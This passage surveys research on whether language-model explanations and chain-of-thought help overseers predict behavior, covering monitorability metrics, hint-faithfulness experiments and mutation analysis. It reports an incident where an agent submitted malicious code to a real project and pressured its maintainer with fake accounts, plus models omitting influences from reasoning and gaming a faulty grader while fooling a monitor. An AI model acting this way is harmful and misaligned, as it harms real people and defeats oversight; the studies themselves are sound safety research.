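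Explanations raised the accuracy of predictions about all 18 models by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible gain. The average gain was 43% of what was possible on questions about diabetes but only 6% on moral dilemmas. Some of the shortfall was unavoidable, because a model that gives different answers on different runs can't be predicted perfectly. For the two models where the team estimated this limit, the highest possible gains were 78% and 91%, and the explanations achieved about 35% for both.

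Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve into the men. An overseer could reasonably have approved the principle, but it failed to predict the second decision.

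Most of the benefit to readers apparently came from information about the task that another capable model could also supply. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the average gain for each family of models fell only slightly, from 30–36% to 28–33%. They interpret the difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of their own decisions that outsiders lack.

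### Human readers become more confident

All the readers in that experiment were language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) reports a test with 28 people. Participants saw a StrategyQA question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, both with and without GPT-4's explanation.

The explanations made people's predictions only slightly more accurate, from 61.4% to 63.4%, but made people much more confident in them, with average confidence rising from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. This is worrying because an overseer who feels they understand a model has a natural reason to stop checking it.

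The type of follow-up question affected accuracy far more than the explanation did. Without explanations, participants were right 82% of the time when the follow-up changed a word such as "some" or "all", but only 36% of the time when it reversed an assumption in the original question. Explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +6 percentage points.

Participants' notes suggest that an explanation helped when it included a criterion that the model also applied to the follow-up, but could hurt when it included a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. One participant reasoned that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and would therefore call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of an explanation leading someone to abandon a correct prediction.

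Language models gained much more from the same kinds of explanations. Accuracy rose by about 31 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. The models could decline to guess, and the weaker one scored only 40.5% on one type of yes/no question without an explanation, so some of its improvement may have come from guessing more often. On the cases that people also judged, the model's prediction matched theirs only about 60% of the time. An automated reader's improvement is therefore poor evidence that a human overseer would also improve.

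### The form of the explanation

Explanations can also come from feature attribution, which identifies influential parts of the input by altering them and measuring how the output changes. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared feature attribution with models' own explanations. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, including some questions that couldn't be answered from the passage. GPT-5-mini then tried to predict each model's answer to a second question about the same passage.

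| Explanation given to the reader | Increase in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model's reasoning before its answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| That sentence and its most influential words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| The model's explanation after its answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The attribution evidence, reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
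| The most influential words alone | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The reworded evidence was more fluent than the fixed template ("The model mainly relies on the following sentences") but much less useful for predicting the model's behavior. Like the near-zero correlation for plausibility, this suggests that a more readable explanation isn't necessarily more predictive.

Reasoning written before the answer had a large advantage here, whereas the two earlier studies of StrategyQA had found little difference. The reading task may explain this, because both questions were about the same passage and step-by-step reasoning about the first could contain facts needed for the second. Accuracy still improved when Hong and Roth gave the reader one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answers. Reasoning by Llama-3-8B raised exact matches by 24.0 points when the reader predicted Llama's own answers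 and by an average of 18.2 points when it predicted those of the other two models. About three-quarters of the benefit therefore carried over to models that hadn't written the reasoning. Much of the benefit is information about the passage, which an overseer might mistake for insight into Llama.

### Training explanations to be predictive

If people's approval is a poor reward for explanations, correct predictions might be a better one. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded a model when a second model could use the first model's chain of thought to predict its answer to a changed question. When the reasoning led to a wrong prediction, the model first tried to rewrite that reasoning. Training then made reasoning that led to correct predictions more likely and reasoning that led to wrong ones less likely.

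In one set of experiments, the researchers planted a hint in the question, such as a professor's opinion about the answer. The changed question omitted the hint. Good reasoning had to acknowledge the hint when it changed the model's answer, and not credit it otherwise. They scored this with the square root of

(share of influential hints detected) × (share of harmless hints correctly dismissed).

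A reader that labels every hint influential scores 0. Training raised the score by about 35 points. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the reader detected 87% of influential hints, up from 12%, while false alarms stayed below 3%.

On more general changed questions, such as asking for the least instead of the most, accuracy rose by only about 2 points. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one is a combined score and the other is plain accuracy. Hase and Potts also deliberately made the general questions hard to predict by keeping only those on which the model and the reader disagreed about the correct answer. Still, the method had far less effect when the relevant change wasn't a known hint.

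Even these small gains didn't always come from better reasoning. Hase and Potts also measured how well the reader could predict from the original answer alone. On two of the four datasets, the benefit of seeing the reasoning grew, from 1.5 to 2.4 points on one and from 1.5 to 3 on the other. On the remaining two, predictions improved because the model's answers had become more consistent, and a reader who never saw the reasoning improved as well. A more consistent model is easier to oversee, but its reasoning isn't necessarily a better account of its decisions.

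Hase and Potts trained separately for planted hints and general changes, and saw no transfer between the two. Training also did little for hints that argued against an answer, raising the score only from 53% to 57%. An overseer who measured success with one familiar type of hint could therefore greatly overestimate how well the explanations would predict other changes.

### Investigating behavior nobody planted

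Planted hints are convenient because researchers know which feature to remove. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for causes that nobody had chosen in advance. Their system, CHIVE, has four stages:

1. It collects 30 responses from a model to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations.
2. An investigating model reads the responses, flags unexpected behavior and writes a fixed yes/no question for measuring it.
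3. The investigator edits the prompt in various ways, collects new responses and measures how often the behavior occurs.
4. A judge checks how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

One prompt contained a function, *randomNum(max, min)*, which picks a random whole number from 0 to *max* − 1 and adds *min*. With inputs of 10 and 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11. The model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the function in 26 of 30 responses, usually giving the range as 2 to 9. When CHIVE renamed the parameters *a* and *b*, which don't suggest limits as *max* and *min* do, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

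Further edits showed that the error depended mostly on both names being present. Renaming only *max* cut the error rate to about 17%, and renaming only *min* cut it to about 7%. The refund agent's fault also depends on two conditions together. But CHIVE's investigator began with a failure and could remove one condition at a time. An overseer who begins with an approved case has to find both conditions.

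Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behavior occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They labeled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discarded the claims in between. This gap reduces labeling mistakes due to random variation. The false claims were still plausible, because each was about an edit the investigator had thought worth trying.

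They then tested whether tools for examining a model's internal activity would help a reader judge the claims. An activation oracle is a model that answers questions about another model's internal activity. A natural-language autoencoder describes that activity in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks it into features with short labels. The score is the probability that a reader ranks a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5:

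| Evidence available to the reader | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation alone | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With the activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With the natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With the sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any reader's score, and two of them lowered Gemini's considerably. The tools often identified both the edited feature and the behavior, but seldom the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder stated the causal link in only three of the 479 claims where the edit did change the behavior. Similar tools have helped auditors find quirks that researchers had planted through training. But those quirks often stand out as foreign to the conversation, while ordinary mistakes usually come from something already in the prompt.

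Karvonen and colleagues also trained two models to explain their own behavior, using CHIVE's findings as examples. Before training, the models' explanations did not help readers judge new claims. After training, they helped the weakest readers but misled the strongest. The models had learned to name specific causes confidently, but they were often wrong. Strong readers could judge the claims fairly well from the conversation alone, so believing a wrong explanation was more likely to make their judgments worse.

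Training the same models to answer yes or no about individual edits worked better. Their scores came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's on conversations they hadn't seen in training. But in a separate experiment with two small models, each predicted the other's behavior as well as its own when it had the same training data. This suggests that the trained models were learning patterns in behavior and had no special access to the causes of their own behavior. Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, found a small advantage for self-explanation.

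Written reasoning can also give the wrong cause. When the model Qwen3-8B had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses. Its chain of thought gave the show's popularity as the reason. The show was first in the list, and when CHIVE moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. An overseer would have had little reason to reject the popularity explanation, but this single edit showed that it was mostly wrong.

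Such an investigation costs about one or two dollars when Claude Opus carries it out, excluding the cost of running the model under study. When a decision matters and an overseer can rerun the model, testing a few changed cases may therefore be affordable and more informative than rereading the explanation.

### Why the studies disagree

The 2026 studies reach quite different conclusions about whether explanations help, but they also gave their readers different information to start with.

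| Study and reader | What the reader had without the explanation | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues, language models | A short record and the model's answer | 3.8 to 10.8 points more accurate |
| Hong and Roth (January), people | A general-knowledge question and the answer | 2 points more accurate |
| Hong and Roth (January), language models | The same | About 15 to 31 points more accurate |
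| Hong and Roth (June), language model | A passage, a question and the answer | 18 to 24 points with prior reasoning, 3 to 4.5 with a later explanation |
| Karvonen and colleagues, language models | The whole conversation, including the full response | No benefit before explanation training |

An explanation can help only if it contains something the reader doesn't already know and can't easily work out. This may partly explain why Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit, since a full response often contains more clues than a one-word answer. It also fits the January result that the weaker language model gained about twice as much as the stronger one. But what readers already know can't explain everything, because people in the January study had plenty of room to improve and still gained very little.

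An overseer of the refund agent could also predict its decisions from the shop's policy alone. The approved explanations only restate that policy, so their 75% precision is no better than what the overseer could have achieved before the review.

### A stated judgment that did not prevent an attack

Outside these experiments, overseers may have to rely on a model's general statements about what it considers acceptable. A security test in July 2026 shows that such statements can be very poor predictors of its actions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing agents on hacking challenges, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The technical report, quoted on software developer Simon Willison's blog, records 19 instances in 122 attempts.

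In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to solve its challenge through a supply-chain attack, compromising software that the target depends on. It submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI reported no resulting harm but was uncertain how far the model recognized that it was acting against real people.

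*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), which AISI published in October, describes a replay of the scenario. The model attacked no less often when it was told that the target was a real, unrelated person. Yet when AISI asked the model about the attack separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. An overseer who read only that answer could rightly have approved it, and would then have wrongly predicted that the model would not attack the maintainer.

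The separate answer wasn't an explanation of the model's decision, so the replay doesn't measure simulation precision in Chen and colleagues' sense. It also doesn't establish what the model believed, because a model can be told that a person is real and still treat the situation as an exercise. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so their restraint may be a poor predictor of what they would do when they believe the target is real.

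## Influences that the approved reasoning leaves out

An explanation can lead an overseer to mispredict a model's other decisions because it contains a false statement or because it omits something that matters. An omission is harder to notice than a false statement because everything in the text may be true. The refund agent's four approved explanations left out a clause that had no effect in those four cases. But an unstated influence, a feature of the input that changes the model's answer without appearing in its reasoning, can also affect the case the overseer is reading.

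### Correct, faithful and complete reasoning

An overseer who approves a model's reasoning may be assuming three separate things about it:

- It is **correct**, meaning that its facts are right and its conclusion follows from them.
- It is **faithful**, meaning that the model used it to reach the answer.
- It is **complete**, meaning that it names everything important that moved the answer.

Suppose the shop also has a language model decide on requests with damaged receipts. For one request, the model compares the legible digits with the sales records, finds a match and pays. The comparison is accurate, a match is a good reason to pay, and the model may have relied on it. But suppose the model pays such requests more often when a staff member has referred them, and rarely mentions the referral. Its reasoning is then correct and possibly faithful but incomplete, and an overseer who checks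 the digits will approve it.

A correct answer is weak evidence of faithful reasoning. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear association between its measures of unfaithfulness and whether the answer was right. The model's uncertainty was a better predictor, because across all the datasets and models in the study, reasoning matched the answer less faithfully when the model was less sure of it.

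In an early hint experiment, Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that a cue in the prompt could bias a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that later reasoning models mentioned the hints they relied on less than 20% of the time.

A model can leave a hint out of its reasoning and still use the rest of that reasoning to reach its answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) gave small models hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". When the models followed a hint, at least 80% of their reasoning texts left it out, for every dataset, model and type of hint. The researchers then replaced each of these texts with three dots. In many settings the answer changed more than 20% of the time, and in one setting 60% of the time. In those cases the model had been using the text,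 even though it omitted the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many texts for the same question. With the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 texts mentioned it rose to nearly 90% for one model and stayed below 50% for the other two. They interpret the increase as a sign that single texts had left the hint out for brevity. That interpretation is open to doubt, because a model that mentioned a hint at random in 10% of its texts would have an 81% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16. Still, an overseer could read several samples instead of one as an easy check. This wouldn't help with every influence, since drawing more texts barely raised the chance that any of them mentioned a hint in the question's metadata.

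### The smallest share of answers an attribute influenced

To find out how much a model leaves out, someone has to know how often an attribute mattered. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, estimate a minimum by deleting the attribute and counting answers:

1. Choose an attribute of the input and a target answer.
2. Run the model many times on the full input. Let *p₁* be the share of runs that give the target answer.
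3. Delete the sentence that contains the attribute and run the model again. Let *p₀* be the new share.
4. Calculate *R* = (*p₁* − *p₀*) / *p₁*, or 0 if the result is negative.
5. Take the runs on the full input that gave the target answer, and let *m* be the share whose reasoning treats the attribute as an influence.
6. Divide *m* by *R*, and count any result above 1 as 1. This is the monitorability score.

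Epidemiologists call *R* the excess fraction. The attribute must have influenced at least this share of target answers, provided that it doesn't make the model more likely to reach the answer on other grounds. A score below 1 means the reasoning mentions the influence less often than that minimum.

Suppose the shop's model grants a refund on a damaged-receipt request in 600 of 1,000 runs when the input includes a staff referral, and in 450 of 1,000 runs without it. Then *R* = (0.60 − 0.45) / 0.60 = 0.25, so at least 150 of the 600 refunds depended on the referral. If the reasoning cites the referral in 30 of those 600 runs, *m* is 0.05 and the score is 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2. In at least 120 runs, then, the refund depended on the referral but the reasoning didn't mention it.

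The true share can be much higher than *R*. The original refund agent grants a large, referred request from a customer with a receipt and a clean account, and would still grant it without the referral. *R* is therefore 0, even though the faulty clause applies and would have been enough for a refund by itself.

The score also depends on a judgment about what a text ought to mention. No text can list everything that affected a model's computation, so Bürger and colleagues require only the key factors. They assume that an attribute is a key factor if it systematically pushes the model toward the target answer and its total effect, *p₁* − *p₀*, isn't tiny. They accept that this could be wrong, since an attribute might only tip close decisions, even if it does so repeatedly. In the damaged-receipt example, someone could reasonably say that the text needn't mention a referral that only settles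 close cases. But an overseer who wants to predict the model's decisions needs to know about a 15-point difference, whether or not the referral counts as a key factor.

The method can't establish whether any single approved text left something out. In the example, at least 150 of the 600 refunds depended on the referral, but the counts don't identify which ones. Rerunning one case without the referral doesn't show whether that refund depended on it, because the model samples its output and the decision could change by chance. Fixing the random choices doesn't solve this, because a small change in the input can alter an early word, after which the two runs diverge. Bürger and colleagues point out that two runs could even produce identical reasoning on the full input but different answers when the attribute is deleted. A test based on changed answers would then classify one of the two identical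 texts as influenced and the other as not influenced.

Reliable estimates therefore require many runs. Bürger and colleagues calculated scores only where deleting the attribute lowered the rate of target answers by more than 8 percentage points. If an attribute has no effect, the chance of a drop that large is up to 14% with 100 runs per version but about 0.02% with 1,000. They used one set of 1,000 runs to select cases and another to calculate the scores. Using the first set for both would have made the scores too low, because the selection favors cases where chance exaggerated the effect.

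A model could get a perfect score by describing every attribute as influential, because the score doesn't penalize false claims of influence. The method can't penalize them because it never proves that an attribute had no influence. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) uses the same ratio and averages it over questions where the attribute has a positive effect.

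### When the model needs its written reasoning

Researchers disagree about whether omissions like these persist when a model can't reach its answer without writing out its reasoning. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, describe and retest an argument that Emmons and colleagues made in 2025. According to that argument, a model that can work out its answer in a single forward pass (one run through its network, which produces one token) may write its reasoning afterwards as a justification, which need not mention the real cause. But if the model needs the text to do the computation, the steps have to appear there, and a monitor can read them.

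Emmons and colleagues gave Google's Gemini models difficult science questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. A simple hint stated the wrong answer in the text around the question, while a complex hint gave a rule that the model had to compute to find it. The models often followed simple hints without saying so. They followed complex hints only slightly more often than chance, and when they did, they often mentioned it.

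Dhoot and colleagues found the same pattern in most of the eleven models they tested, which came from six families. With simple hints, the rate at which models followed a hint without mentioning it exceeded chance by 3 percentage points in the most open models and by 38 points in GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models. The experiment doesn't show whether a model was unable to decode a complex hint or decoded it and chose not to use it.

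Bürger and colleagues object that needing the text for the answer is different from needing it for the influence. They define four levels of necessity, each of which includes the requirements of the level before it:

| Level | What the model needs its written reasoning for | Example, where a patient's age affects a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The model could give the diagnosis at once |
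| 1 | Reaching the answer | The model has to convert laboratory values in writing, but can take age into account in one step at the end |
| 2 | Processing the influence | Age subtly biases the written reasoning and can't be added separately |
| 3.*m* | At least *m* consecutive forward passes devoted mainly to the influence | The model has to reason about age at length |

The argument was tested on a medical task in which a model chooses among 10 thyroid conditions using 22 patient attributes. The written reasoning counted as necessary when the model, forced to answer at once, had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis. In these cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of Qwen3-8B's correct answers, and an attribute called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence. The percentages are averages over cases where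 the attribute had a clear effect, so they don't describe all patients.

Neither influence is necessarily a fault, since both made the correct diagnosis more likely. The researchers suggest that the model may have applied different reference values to men and women without writing that down. A doctor might approve of using different values, but a doctor who read only the approved reasoning would wrongly expect the model to treat a man and a woman with the same laboratory values alike.

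To test whether these omissions reached Level 2, the researchers took reasoning that the model had written without the attribute and found the earliest point at which its preferred answer stopped changing. They then put the attribute back into the prompt, keeping the text and the model's internal record of it fixed. If the model could add the influence at the end, the answer should have shifted by about the full effect. It shifted by only about 7% of that for sex and 14% for "query on thyroxine", so most of the influence had worked through the reasoning while the model was writing it.

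This result exposes a gap in one formal definition of completeness. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) defines reasoning as complete if, once someone knows the text *C*, the prompt *P* gives almost no further information about the answer *A*, or *I(P; A | C)* ≈ 0. This test can detect a hint that affects the answer without affecting the text. But suppose a staff referral makes the shop's model more likely to write that the digits match, and that sentence then settles the decision. The text fully predicts the refund, so it counts as complete, although a reader would not learn from it that the referral mattered.

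Both sides of the dispute accept that a model's reasoning can leave out the real cause of its behavior when the model doesn't need that reasoning. They may also agree about the most demanding cases. Bürger and colleagues think the complex hints used by Emmons and colleagues very likely reached Level 3.*m*, since the model had to spend many steps on the hint itself. They expect reasoning to become monitorable when *m* is large enough, but they didn't test this or estimate how large *m* has to be. Even at that level, a model might process an influence at length while writing about something else. Nobody has measured which level a dangerous behavior would reach. Bürger and colleagues studied only harmless tasks and models of at most 31 billion parameters, and their experiments still took about 5,000 hours of GPU time.

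Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, offer some evidence about demanding influences, which take more reasoning to act on. They asked models to make everyday choices, such as which flight to book, and added a passing remark against the option a model normally preferred. In one version, the remark stated a fact directly, such as that an airline's parent company had broken wage laws. In another, the model could connect the airline to the offense only by combining facts scattered through the prompt. A monitor detected the influence in 12% of changed choices in the simple version and 51% in the demanding one, so it still missed about half of the demanding influences. For three of the seven models, the monitor could read only summaries of the reasoning, though two of those three had the largest increases in detection.

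How demanding a task is also depends on the model. Most of the models needed written reasoning to connect six facts, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 could connect that many without it, so the researchers gave them chains of fifteen. Dhoot and colleagues found a similar spread with multi-digit multiplication, where being allowed to reason in writing raised Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy by at most 12 percentage points and GPT-5.5's by 44 to 56. An overseer therefore can't assume that a task one model needs written reasoning to solve will also require it of another.

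Dhoot and colleagues found that models usually mentioned complex hints even when they could have decoded them without writing out the steps, so necessity isn't the only reason influences appear in the text. This helps current monitoring, but it depends on a habit that could disappear if training rewards a model for satisfying a monitor.

### Measuring many kinds of monitorability

The experiments so far examine why a model gave an answer, but an overseer may also want to know how the model worked or what it is about to do. Guan and colleagues (2025) built tests for all three. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes three types: intervention tests check whether an outside influence is visible in the reasoning, process tests check whether the reasoning reveals the steps needed to solve a task, and outcome-property tests check whether it predicts some property of the final response. The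 monitor's success rate measures monitorability. For interventions, Guan and colleagues also use the excess fraction, which they call the minimum attributable-to-intervention fraction.

According to Duzan and Stickland, leading models scored roughly 0.7 to 0.8 across the whole set. The score is the share of real cases the monitor detects multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly clears. Duzan and Stickland calculated the same score for their own tests, where a passing detail influenced the answer and nobody had asked the model to hide anything. It was 0.81 for choosing a software library, 0.49 for rating people and texts, 0.18 for hard exam questions where the position of earlier answers served as a hint, and 0.16 for everyday choices. An overseer who relied on the average would greatly overestimate how well the monitor works on the last two. The monitor was also told which detail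 to look for, whereas an overseer reading an ordinary case would not be.

A well-meant instruction made the remarks' influence harder to detect. When Duzan and Stickland told the models to base everyday choices on practical factors such as price and timing, the remarks changed almost as many choices as before, but the monitor's detection rate fell from 16% to 5%. The resulting reasoning would probably have looked better to an overseer because it showed the influence less often.

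Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, adapted Guan and colleagues' tests for a Google model that repeatedly revises a whole block of text instead of writing one token after another. Between revisions, the model passes along lists of numbers that people can't read directly, which could have made its reasoning much harder to monitor. The researchers found it about as easy to monitor as the corresponding conventional model, but they warn that this result depends on details of its design and training.

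### What the reasoning has to share with the output

The dispute over necessity also has a mathematical side. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, consider a prompt *X*, written reasoning *Z*, an output *O*, and a property *Y* of that output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. Mutual information, written *I*, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let δ be the accuracy that the best possible monitor gains from reading *Z* as well as *X*. Then

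0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 *I(Y; Z | X)*).

If the reasoning contains no information about the property beyond what the prompt already gives, no monitor can benefit from reading it. Information about the output in general isn't enough, because it splits into two parts:

*I(O; Z | X)* = *I(Y; Z | X)* + *I(O; Z | Y, X)*.

The last term is information about everything in the output other than *Y*. Suppose a model is equally likely to use either of two algorithms in a program, and its reasoning always reveals which. It also sometimes stores the expected test answers in the program, independently of the algorithm, and never writes about doing so. The reasoning contains one bit of information about the program and none about the cheating. If the model needs its reasoning to reach an output, the left-hand side is positive, but the part useful for monitoring may still be zero. The theorem is about properties of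 outputs, so it doesn't directly apply to unstated influences, but it shows why a model's need for its reasoning isn't enough to guarantee successful monitoring.

Real monitors also fall short of the best possible one. Anwar and colleagues distinguish the information gap, where the monitor can't work out from the reasoning what the model will do, from elicitation error, where it misjudges the property it is checking for even if it knows the output. They expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models. An overseer makes this kind of error if they follow every step of a proof but don't know what a valid proof requires.

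Training can change how much the reasoning reveals. In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems with a faulty grader that accepted any negative number. They also rewarded the model for satisfying a monitor that read its reasoning. It learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then give a negative answer. Adding a reward for information shared between the reasoning and the output reduced the cheating and made the reasoning more revealing, without labeled examples of cheating.

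### Five conditions for monitoring

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, arrange the requirements for monitoring as a chain, in which a failure at any point undermines what comes after it. They propose that developers publish one indicator for each condition:

| Condition | Proposed indicator |
|---|---|
| The written reasoning exists, and the model needs it for complex tasks | Access for qualified outsiders to the raw reasoning and relevant details of the model's design |
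| People can read it | A legibility rating from 0 to 4 |
| It is faithful | Scores on several tests for different kinds of unfaithfulness |
| The monitor catches harmful behavior | The share of harmful behavior that escapes the monitor |
| Reading it improves on watching actions alone | The difference in the monitor's performance with and without it |

Overseers can tell from reading a text that it exists and is readable, but the other conditions need separate evidence. Davies and Bearman recommend several tests for faithfulness because reasoning can be unfaithful in different ways. Planted cues can expose justifications written after the fact. Altering or removing the reasoning can show whether the model depends on it, and rewording it can reveal information hidden in the exact choice of words. Completeness is not a separate condition in the chain. Tests with planted cues bear on it most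 directly, but they cover only the influences somebody chose to plant.

Davies and Bearman audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. They found that no developer had reported all five indicators, although each was reported by at least one. The developers also used different tests, so their figures are hard to compare.

Some of those disclosures were unfavorable. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". OpenAI says its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it has seen no evidence of reasoning hidden in ordinary text. It is still investigating what the trend means for more capable models.

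### Coverage when the list of reasons is incomplete

As in the refund review, an overseer can cover every stated reason while the unstated influences never vary, and each additional influence makes the coverage figure more misleading. Suppose an overseer reads every combination of the stated conditions while *n* unstated yes/no influences stay fixed. The coverage figure will be 100%, but the review will include only 1 in 2ⁿ of the combinations that affect the model's decisions. That is half of them with one unstated influence and about 3% with five.

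Approving more cases doesn't correct the coverage figure if their explanations omit the same influences, because the list of conditions stays the same. Measuring simulation precision helps only if the changed questions happen to vary an omitted influence. A low monitorability score is more useful because it identifies a specific influence that belongs on the list. Once the shop's overseer adds staff referral to the conditions for damaged receipts, a review that contained no referred requests covers only half of the combinations instead of all of them.

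Bürger and colleagues could test all 22 attributes of the thyroid patients because the dataset listed them. Karvonen and colleagues had no such list when they ran their search on models that reason in writing. They found many behaviors whose causes were hard to predict even from the visible reasoning. A customer's letter to the shop could contain dozens of details that might affect a refund, and the overseer would have to choose which to test.

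## Planting known flaws to test the review

An overseer who can't test every detail of a customer's letter can learn what kinds of fault a review would catch by planting known faults and counting how many are found. Software engineers call this mutation analysis. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward published the method in 1978, and the planted flaws in the coverage experiments came from it.

### How mutation analysis works

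A tester makes copies of a program and puts one small change into each, such as replacing "and" with "or" or deleting a statement. The tester then runs the tests on every changed copy, called a mutant, and a mutant counts as caught if at least one test fails. To catch it, a test has to run the changed code, the change has to produce a wrong value, and the wrong value has to reach something the test checks.

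Some mutants behave exactly like the original program on every input. No test can catch these equivalent mutants, so the tester sets them aside:

mutation score = mutants caught / (mutants planted − equivalent mutants).

For example, suppose a mutant of the shop's intended rule adds a clause that pays referred requests with a receipt and no flag. The policy already pays those requests, so the clause changes nothing. Equivalent mutants are usually harder to recognize than this one, and looking for them can take a lot of work even in small programs.

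Suppose the refund overseer makes six mutants of the intended rule, which is to refund when there is a receipt and no flag. The overseer then reads each mutant's decisions on the same four small, unreferred requests as before.

| Mutant: refund if ... | Wrong decisions in all 16 cases | Wrong decisions in the 4 reviewed cases | Caught? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 4 | 1 | yes |
| not F | 4 | 1 | yes |
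| R or not F | 8 | 2 | yes |
| R and F | 8 | 2 | yes |
| (R and not F) or S | 6 | 0 | no |
| (R and not F) or (A and S) | 3 | 0 | no |

The review catches four of the six mutants, a score of 67%. It catches all four that garble the receipt and flag conditions but neither of the two that add a condition. The last mutant is the shop's actual agent. The referral clause by itself causes six wrong decisions, more than either of the first two mutants, so the rarity of wrong decisions doesn't explain the misses.

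The overseer could raise the score to 100% by reading one more case, a large, referred request without a receipt, which an agent with either addition would wrongly pay. But that review would still miss an agent that pays large requests that staff have *not* referred. A perfect score covers only the mutants the overseer listed.

### Two assumptions behind the score

Mutants, which are programs with small planted faults, are useful only if tests that catch them are also likely to catch real faults. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write nearly correct programs, so real faults are small slips like the planted ones. The coupling effect is the hypothesis that tests good enough to catch simple faults will also catch most complex ones.

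For programs, the evidence is fairly favorable. *Mind the Gap* (Jain, Kalburgi and colleagues, 2023) reports that experiments with mutants that combine several changes have supported the coupling effect, and that earlier research found mutants can often stand in for real faults. Zhao and colleagues' comparison of test-writing models gives similar support. In Hamidi and colleagues' experiment, however, tests chosen for their mutation score still missed most of the hard faults.

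Both assumptions are weaker for language models. The refund agent picked up its rule from examples, so there was no competent programmer to get it nearly right. The rule's flaw was an extra condition rather than an error in an existing one.

The coupling effect can also fail in the refund example, depending on which cases the overseer uses to catch the simple faults. Suppose the overseer plants two simple faults, one that pays every large request and one that pays every referred request. The overseer catches both by adding two requests without receipts to the review, one large but unreferred and the other small but referred. The real agent correctly refuses both requests and passes, because its fault appears only when a request is both large and referred. If the overseer had instead added a single large, referred request without a receipt, the review would have caught all three faults.

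### A score for the cases and the overseer together

In ordinary mutation testing, a tool compares each mutant's behavior with the original program's. Staats and colleagues replace that comparison with the oracle that will judge the real tests. A set of tests *TS* and an oracle *o* are adequate for a set of mutants *M* if

for every *m* in *M*, there is some *t* in *TS* for which *o(t, m)* is false.

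A mutant is caught only if a case exposes it and the overseer objects to that case. The score therefore measures the cases and the overseer together. As in the doubled-input example, a strength in one can partly make up for a weakness in the other.

If an overseer who mistakenly believes the shop wants to pay large, referred requests read all sixteen cases for every mutant, they would catch five of the six mutants. They would approve the other because it does exactly what they expect. An overseer who knows the policy would catch all six using the same cases. Reading the cases a second time would not change either result.

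An overseer who objects to everything also catches all six planted flaws, and the formula doesn't penalize false alarms. The score therefore means little unless the overseer also reviews an unaltered agent and someone counts the objections to it. A fair trial would mix altered and unaltered agents without telling the overseer which is which.

### The oracle gap

When a score is low, the overseer needs to know whether to read more cases or to judge them better. Jain and colleagues propose comparing the score with coverage. Their oracle gap is

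oracle gap = coverage − mutation score.

A large positive gap suggests that the tests run a lot of code without checking it well, while a negative gap suggests that they check well but don't run some of the code. The two figures count different things, so Jain and colleagues use only the sign and rough size of the difference.

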